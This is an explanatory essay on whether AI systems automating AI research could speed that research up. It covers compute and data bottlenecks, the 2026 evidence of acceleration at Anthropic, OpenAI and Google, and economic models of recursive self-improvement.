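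### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if a company had much less labour than it has now. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers who have a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 staff, none better than the median employee at a leading AI company today. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers who think so fast that they effectively have 50 years.

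Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieved in at most a tenth of the time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would progress much more slowly than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would progress only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at roughly the amount companies happen to have.

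The formula offers one explanation. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, a company that loses nine tenths of its labour produces about 5.5 times less, but one that gets ten times as much labour produces only 1.8 times more. The effects differ this much because the company started with a balanced mix of labour and compute, as a company that spends sensibly probably would. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise the problem and compare it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it.

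They doubt that this makes a big difference, because the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and research kept benefiting from both inputs. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do. Those aliens could be just as convinced, wrongly, that faster researchers would gain them little.

A participant in the discussion of the essay replied that compute had grown but the number of experiments near the size of the largest models had not, since those models had grown too. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point. Another participant thought that SlowCorp would do badly mainly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always had slow staff would have automated more of its tuning and learned to train models faster in parallel. SlowCorp would then fall less far behind, which would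 weaken the argument for a large speed-up at AutomatedCorp. The thought experiment is a good reason not to assume that labour has stopped mattering, but its twentyfold figure is not a measurement.

### Getting more out of each chip

Whether large experiments are essential depends partly on how well small ones predict their results. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model:

number of useful experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

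Researchers with enough compute for one full training run can run only one experiment if it has to be full-size (*x* is 1), but a thousand if experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative (*x* is 1,000). So if automated researchers were better than people at learning from small experiments, they could relieve a shortage of compute without new chips.

Choosing better experiments has a similar effect. If the 2.3-fold saving in compute from Jaffe and Sherburn's test applied to all of a company's experiments, the doubling in the example with an elasticity of 0.5 would become a 4.6-fold increase. But the saving might be smaller for experiments that take weeks.

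Forethought's interviewees expected automation to help small experiments most, because writing the code is usually their largest cost. Companies normally find most of the bugs at smaller sizes before running a large experiment. Some useful work needs little compute at any stage. One interviewee mentioned better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning, which specialises an existing model for a particular purpose. Companies could make many more specialised models if they had more people.

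The objection is that some tricks work only on large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one of the interviewees thought it might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The sceptic in Greenblatt's exchange gave a similar example. Companies train reasoning models by rewarding them for correct answers, and a model as weak as GPT-2 would almost never produce one, so it would have little to learn from. A laboratory with only small models could have tested both ideas thousands of times and wrongly concluded that they were useless.

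Other participants in that exchange pointed to studies that ran old algorithms on modern amounts of compute and new algorithms on old amounts. As they understood the results, the newer algorithms did better in both cases, so most improvements must carry over at least partly between scales. The sceptic replied that the newer algorithms' advantage was probably much greater on large models, which would make it hard to recognise the best ideas in small tests. Both could be right if small experiments are good enough for finding many modest improvements but bad at finding the few that change the field.

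Companies deal with this by testing an idea in several experiments of increasing size and checking whether the improvement follows a smooth trend. Douglas said the trend does not always hold, so an AI company has to keep running large experiments to find out whether the results of its small ones are misleading.

Greenblatt suggested another solution in the discussion of the slow corporations. A company with abundant automated labour could stop scaling up its largest models and aim for a training run of about 10^25 operations, so that it could run many experiments close to full size. By Greenblatt's estimate, the lost training compute would equal slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress, which such a company might soon make up. Kaplan's figures make this strategy look more practical, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models not much larger than that. But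 it would not help with discoveries that appear only in still larger models.

### Data

A company with enough people, chips and good ideas could still lack suitable training data. Lambert argues in Interconnects that AI research depends heavily on examining data and building intuition, and that automation would bring very fast progress only if the main difficulties were efficient computing and implementation. In one project, Lambert and colleagues found that training a model on a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. They had not been aiming for that, and an agent that only tried to raise a score might not have looked for it.

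Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that AI research itself takes many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and collecting it might be slow. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, for example, companies would need months of recordings and then more time to learn how to use them. Such delays could extend the transition by several years.

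Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which makes practice environments for several leading AI companies, sees a shortage of experts in that work. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and few such people exist. OpenAI's own figures fit this account. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of their attempts to build environments for training and testing models, one of their lowest success rates.

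Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. People learn from far less data than AI systems need. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A much more efficient way of learning must therefore be possible, and automated researchers might find it quickly. AI companies can also make their own data wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, they can have a model generate mathematics problems and solutions, keep the solutions that are correct, and train the next model on them. Spending on outside data has also reached billions of dollars a year.

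In mathematics and much of coding, companies can use compute to generate more training examples, so a shortage of data is largely a shortage of compute. By some estimates, data generation already uses around a fifth of companies' compute. Reed's argument is more convincing for skills such as running a long research programme, where there are few examples and nobody can check the outcome quickly. Davidson may be right that a more efficient learner would need only a few examples, but someone has to invent that learner first, and Reed doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at inventing new paradigms.

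### The view from inside Anthropic

METR has had the best opportunity of any outside organisation to see what limits research inside an AI company. Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data and interview researchers for a report on how fast the company was progressing. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

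METR's finding is good evidence that no shortage had stopped the acceleration by late 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen with far more automation. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the labour raises output by a third, and multiplying it by ten raises output by about 80%. A company at that stage would have seen clear gains from every improvement in its agents, but its output would already be close to the ceiling. A further ninetyfold increase in labour would raise output by only another 10%.

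## How much has automation sped up AI research so far?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had between early 2024 and late 2025, probably mainly because it was using AI in its own research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change in the pace of progress, and Google has reported no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

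Other numbers from these companies sound far more dramatic, but most of them measure something else.

### Code, uplift and acceleration

The latest figures for Anthropic cover three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What it measures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Code that each engineer contributes per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Uplift | How much more staff think they get done with AI than without it | About 12 times |
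| Acceleration | How fast the models improve, compared with an earlier period | About 2 times |

The code figure covers the third quarter of 2026 and comes from the company's October securities filing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that code per engineer in the second quarter was 8 times its 2024 level, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The same warning applies to the newer figure. If code were a good measure of research, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster between the two quarters, and nothing else suggests that it did.

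The amount of code grows so fast partly because engineers give agents jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not gain four years of research from them, because it would never have had an engineer spend four years on them.

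Uplift is a more relevant measure. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That wording should exclude most work like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported an average uplift of around 12 times, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

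METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons: staff answered informal Slack polls without much thought, and one person's improvement is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey, including its sample size and how it framed questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

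Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold uplift would help Anthropic as much as having its technical employees do all their work four times faster without AI. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful. An employee might honestly report finishing coding tasks four times faster but still spend much of the week on work that AI hardly speeds up.

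Even a true twelvefold uplift could speed up research only modestly, because research also needs chips. In the earlier formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weights, 12 times the labour produces only about 1.8 times the research at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 3.5 times at an elasticity of 1.

The size of the productivity uplift therefore matters for how much further research could speed up. If staff are 12 times as productive but research is only about twice as fast, something other than labour must be limiting it considerably, and better agents might add little. If the uplift is closer to 4, the formula gives a doubling at an elasticity of 1, and research speed is not near a limit. The lower productivity figure would thus be the better sign for further acceleration. Nobody has measured the uplift well enough to tell which figure is right.

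### What METR found at Anthropic

METR carried out its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. METR is a non-profit funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of information. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the report at length, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains its models, figures for training compute and spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also saw data that attributed progress to particular employees, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic kept especially sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a few pieces of information.

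The most important public number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR expressed the same result in terms of time, saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

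METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which makes sense because the interval covers the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores but not the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

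Anthropic had published a speedup figure of about 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that only Anthropic could use. The Indian Express reports that these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

The unreleased models also help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for several years, jumps by 9 points when one exceptional model comes out, and then goes back to rising by 10 a year. Anyone who measured the year of the jump would find 19 points of progress and conclude that the pace had nearly doubled. According to thezvi, the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with Mythos Preview as the jump, but the scores of the unreleased models do not. This is a good reason to take the acceleration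 seriously, though a few months of extra data cannot show how long it will last.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that the faster progress did not come from buying chips faster, because Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow any faster than before. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

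If Anthropic's total progress doubled while compute kept growing at its old pace, its methods must have been improving more than twice as fast as before. Suppose a quarter of the earlier progress came from extra training compute and three quarters from better methods. If total progress rose from 1 to 2 and compute still contributed 0.25, the contribution of methods rose from 0.75 to 1.75, or 2.3 times as much.

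The 80% figure also helps to explain the apparent contradiction between METR's doubling and Anthropic's own assessment. In August, Anthropic told investors and the public in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR's doubling instead compares Anthropic's progress with its own past progress. If progress went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have reached 1.2 without AI's contribution, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

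But part of the disagreement was real. METR compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's finding that no bottleneck stood in the way of further acceleration covered only the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. People who use the finding to forecast an imminent explosion of progress are relying on one of the least certain parts of the assessment.

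### Evidence that the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and explain which kinds of evidence were missing. In its summary, which appears in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

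Seeing all the evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed among themselves, though most of those who worked on the project came to believe in the doubling.

METR does not seem to have been looking for this result, which makes it more credible. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research normally brings diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute. Greenblatt, who had argued earlier that fast engineering could matter a great deal, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. When sceptics change their minds after seeing private data, that is better evidence than enthusiasts' continued belief, but weaker evidence than the data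 itself.

METR listed reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It might be too high if the index puts too much weight on tasks with answers that are easy to check, if METR underrated causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if further automation is already speeding up progress more. Some evidence also suggested that the index had at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

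### OpenAI's record

OpenAI published two reports on its own research, in September and November 2026. In the second, it divides its measurements into research inputs, the research process, and the resulting improvement in models. Most of the figures are in the first two groups.

The amount of work agents do has grown very quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each being eight hours of continuous work by one agent) for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents had still worked fewer hours in total than the people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The November report uses a slightly different measure, agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which rose from 0.5 in May to 5.7 in October. iXBT reports that by then more than two thirds of researchers were running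 at least four agents at once at busy times, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

These are inputs, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts for as much as one that solves the problem. OpenAI therefore also estimated how often its agents finished a task without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
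| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could raise the success rate a lot even if the agents never improved. For example, agents that succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would have an overall success rate of 23% if 26% of their tasks were easy. If people learned what the agents were good at and the share of easy tasks rose to 72%, the success rate would double to 46%. The bias could also go the other way, because people tend to give harder work to an assistant they have come to trust. OpenAI said in its September report that researchers were assigning longer and more complex tasks than before, which makes it less likely that easier work explains the whole improvement.

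If most of the improvement is real, agents may have become more than twice as useful in practice. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a success rate of 23%, delegating the task saves an average of about 11 minutes. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. This might be why so many researchers started using agents heavily within a few months, even though the agents still failed more than half the time.

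There is less evidence about results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Help Net Security notes that researchers also had more compute available at the time, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to agents. Code per contributor had risen several-fold from its level before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, but OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code do not necessarily mean more research progress.

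The only figure for the models themselves is much smaller. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate for the whole field, 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with 90% for Anthropic.

That comparison probably makes OpenAI's acceleration look too small. Epoch AI's period includes most of OpenAI's, so any recent speed-up affects both figures. OpenAI also compared its own models with an industry trend, so the figures don't show whether OpenAI itself has sped up. Even so, OpenAI's agents do 11 times as much work as they did in May, and the company would have had reason to publish a large acceleration if it had seen one. In the survey, OpenAI's researchers valued their agents at 30% of their team's compute, which also suggests that the benefit is substantial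 but not transformative.

### Google's more modest assessment

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, gives the most cautious assessment of the three. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some components of AI research are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

The words "end-to-end" matter because, as Amdahl's law implies, a company can automate much of its coding without making the whole process, from idea to better model, much faster. "Significant" has no fixed meaning here. In August, Anthropic called its own research significantly faster when it believed the speed-up was less than twofold.

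Google's finding is still hard to reconcile with a doubling, unless the two companies have had different experiences. They may have, since Anthropic and OpenAI have built much of their business around coding agents, and a company whose researchers adopted such tools a few months later would also see the effects later. But no outside organisation has examined Google's internal data as METR did Anthropic's, so there is little evidence on whether Google's research is slower to change or Google is using a stricter standard.

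### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap may come from the choice of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. Todd guessed that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics matters more at the top end of Epoch AI's.

The mix of subjects in an index can considerably change the acceleration it shows. Suppose that models used to gain 10 points a year in both coding and mathematics, and now gain 20 in coding but still 10 in mathematics. An index that is 80% coding would go from 10 points a year to 18, while one that is 30% coding would go from 10 to 13. Two companies could therefore report accelerations of 1.8 and 1.3 times for the same models. Real indices are not simple averages, but the mix affects them in a similar way.

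Todd thinks Anthropic's index is the better one to watch for the feedback loop in premise 4, because coding agents do more than mathematicians to speed up AI research. That seems right, but it also means the index may rise fastest in the area where automated research is easiest, and may overstate how much faster the models are improving at everything else.

The starting point of a comparison also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for changes of pace by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and checking how well each predicts results not used in the fitting. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented these models, so the pace of progress has jumped before without much automation. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024,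 before any reasoning model was on sale. OpenAI's comparison begins in late 2024, when the first ones were already out, so its baseline is harder to beat.

The same difficulty applies to METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. According to Anthropic, that length used to double every seven months and has lately doubled about every four. This 1.75-fold acceleration is close to METR's estimate, but the match is weaker evidence that automation sped up research than it looks. Todd dates the change in trend to after 2024, and some of it probably came before agents were doing much research.

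Anthropic's slow start could also inflate the result. If the company's normal pace were 20% higher than the pace METR recorded for the earlier period, the result would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. On the other hand, a company that counts only its released models will miss several months of its most recent progress, when its agents have been most capable.

Steady growth in compute does not by itself cause an acceleration on these indices, but faster growth could. METR had the figures to rule this out for Anthropic. OpenAI has not published an equivalent analysis, so even its modest 17% might partly reflect faster growth in compute.

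The most reasonable estimate seems to be that research at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 2, with AI as the largest cause by late 2026. The evidence for the other two companies is too thin for a separate estimate, but it makes it less likely that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

### Who has the ideas

Agents have taken over much more of the implementation than of the thinking. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code before February 2025, over 80% by May 2026 and over 90% by September. One employee said that "humans have ideas" and that the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

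Suppose part of the research became ten times faster and the rest did not change. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, that part must have been about 56% of the work for the overall pace to double, or about 44% for the 1.7-fold speed-up that AI might have caused. Both are plausible shares for implementation in a company where people used to write all the code. The employee's remark and METR's estimate are therefore quite consistent, and the acceleration can be explained without any improvement in the quality of ideas.

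OpenAI's agents also do mostly practical work. The company's researchers use them more at every stage of research than they did in January, but writing code for research and infrastructure is still by far the largest use, and high-level planning remained rare in August. The researchers said that people came up with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

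However, agents still struggle with some implementation work and do better at some tasks that require thinking. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of research communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. They succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 35% of the time at launching training runs. Much of the work left to human researchers is therefore difficult engineering rather than coming up with ideas.

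Humans may also be directing a smaller share of research. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Relying on a company's models to grade how much of the work they lead is risky, and leading routine engineering is much easier than choosing a research programme. METR's interviewees were more conservative, saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but they too saw signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own.

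It is also becoming harder to tell who had an idea. According to Infobae, an OpenAI researcher told the company that the main idea behind a piece of work on GPT-6.2 Astra was their own, but that it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The idea would count as the researcher's, but without Codex's suggestion it might have stayed in the backlog with other promising ideas that did not quite work.

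## Would automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

A company that doubles its computing power speeds up its research once and then continues at the new pace. Automating research might also give only a one-time speedup. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, says some people see the recent doubling at Anthropic as a one-time jump. But Premise 4 requires each improvement in AI systems to speed up the search for the next one by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it.

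People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both possibilities. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI ability to AI progress, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research done without people. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask a clearer question, which is whether the feedback effects are strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if a company adds no people and no training compute.

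### The simplest model of the loop

Most attempts to answer this start from a model that economists use for technological progress in general. *A* is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it, and *R* is research effort. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, the effect that Bloom and colleagues studied. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises.

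Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good can run twice as many researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*, so

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which gives an *r* of 1.2. Each doubling of software takes about 0.93 of the time of the last. With β = 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the later ones go as follows:

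| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten doublings | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. The two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or two. They differ greatly later on, because at an *r* of 1.2 the doubling time shrinks so quickly that *A* becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. Nobody expects that to happen, because software must eventually approach a physical limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* will fall below 1 before then. It is unclear how much progress would come first.

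Full automation would also cause a jump in the speed of progress, whatever the value of *r*. If a company went from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 100,000, a λ of 0.6 would make its progress about 16 times as fast. The research workforce could grow even more than that. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The chips can produce roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) each day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and it leaves no chips for experiments.

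A feedback loop that fades can therefore still produce several months of very fast progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought work through a case in which the first doubling after automation takes one month and *r* is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year before progress slows down. That might be nearly as hard to prepare for as an explosion.

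### What a backlog of ideas adds

A surplus of untried ideas would make the start faster. Suppose a laboratory's backlog contains enough good ideas for three doublings, and its automated researchers complete each doubling in a month. In the fading case from the table, those doublings would otherwise have taken 6, 6.7 and 7.4 months, so the backlog saves about 17 months. But the fourth doubling takes 8.2 months, as it would have without the backlog, and the fifth takes longer.

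The backlog of ideas that people left untried does not by itself raise *r*, because its size affects neither how well researchers divide their work nor how quickly new improvements get harder to find. It would raise *r* only if better AI systems kept refilling it with good ideas, which would lower β. AI systems produce more ideas as they improve, but many of them are alike, and it is unclear whether the supply of good ones grows fast enough.

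An early burst could also mislead forecasters. Someone who saw three doublings in three months might conclude that *r* was very high, just before progress slowed to a doubling every eight months. Part of the recent acceleration at Anthropic could be such a burst, if agents have been working through useful jobs that nobody had time for.

The burst could still matter if it came before full automation. Three extra doublings might let AI systems take over the remaining research tasks, in which case the loop would start a year or more earlier because of the backlog.

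### Estimating *r* from history

Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates research completely. If software has improved at a steady rate for years, *R*^λ × *A*^(−β) must have stayed about the same, so

*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Forethought cites a study of algorithms across computer science, in which the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Together, these rates suggest an *r* of 4, though according to the paper, the job and degree figures are a very rough guide to research effort.

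More careful estimates, most of them by Epoch AI, use measures such as the number of researchers in a field:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, for which the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. These figures mostly measure the compute needed to train a system, so they exclude improvements in how companies refine and use a system after training, as well as new abilities. Forethought thinks correcting for each omission could double the estimate, and its best guess is 1 to 4.

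But those fields had growing computing power as they improved, while the automated researchers in the model have a fixed amount. Suppose software improved by 40% a year while the number of researchers grew by 20% and experiment compute by 60%. Counting only the researchers gives an *r* of 2. If labour and compute matter equally, however, total research input grew by about 40%, and *r* is 1. On fixed chips, only the labour half of the input would grow with the software, which lowers the effective *r* to 0.5. The feedback loop would then fade quickly instead of producing the explosion that an *r* of 2 suggested.

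Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, with the lower values applying if progress depends on large experiments. The correction is sensible, but nobody knows how big it should be, and the range includes values at which research would keep speeding itself up and values at which it would not. The paper's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is therefore a judgement about where in that range the true value lies.

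Chan and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in a policy paper that uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. These estimates cover three areas of AI research, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

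They then estimate how fast progress would accelerate. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software would take about 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The weak point in this calculation is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. In the standard version of the model, λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of 17 months. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon the acceleration becomes noticeable depends just as much on λ.

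It also depends on how fast software is improving at the start. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months, halfway between estimates of eight months for training them and about four months for running them. The 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' example comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025. *From AGI to ASI* describes this rate as a gain of about sixfold a year, compared with about threefold a year in older work on image recognition.

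If the first doubling took eight months instead of 4.5, Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration would take about two and a half years. But faster progress does not by itself mean a higher *r*, because companies have also been hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Some of the best software improvements may have depended on those chips. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

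The true value could also be higher, because the model represents a better AI system as a larger number of equally capable researchers. This leaves out Tadepalli's point about mediocre and brilliant researchers. If AI systems keep getting more brilliant, research effort could grow faster than *A*.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually very optimistic about technology, estimates from current data that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

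The strength of the loop can be thought of, roughly, as the extra progress that each bit of progress causes. At a strength of 0.2, a 10% improvement leads to another 2%, then another 0.4%, and eventually totals 12.5%. At 0.9, the same improvement eventually totals 100%, and at 1 the total grows without limit. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds only about 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway.

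Naam's estimate seems to rest on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the effects along it. For example, they might multiply how much an improvement in AI speeds up research by how much that speedup improves AI. Their rough calculation also suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

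Two of the economists behind the model, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, are much less confident than Naam about the outcome. In their note for METR, they call the model's numbers very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain number is how much an increase in AI ability speeds up the discovery of better methods, which is the central step in the loop. They consider several possible limits, including shortages of data and compute and the possibility that AI systems will get better only at AI research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

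Naam and Forethought may also both be right, because they are describing different stages of automation. Suppose *r* would be 1.2 under full automation, but AI systems do only 15% of the research today. If people and AI systems contribute in proportion to their shares, the strength of the loop is about 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, far below the 1 it needs to sustain itself. It would pass 1 once AI systems did more than about 83% of the work. A weak loop today is therefore good evidence that no explosion has begun, but little evidence about whether one would follow full automation.

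Naam replies that improvements would keep getting harder to find even if AI systems did all the work. That is true, but β already accounts for it. The disagreement is over whether *r* is above or below 1, and the historical estimates are too uncertain to settle it.

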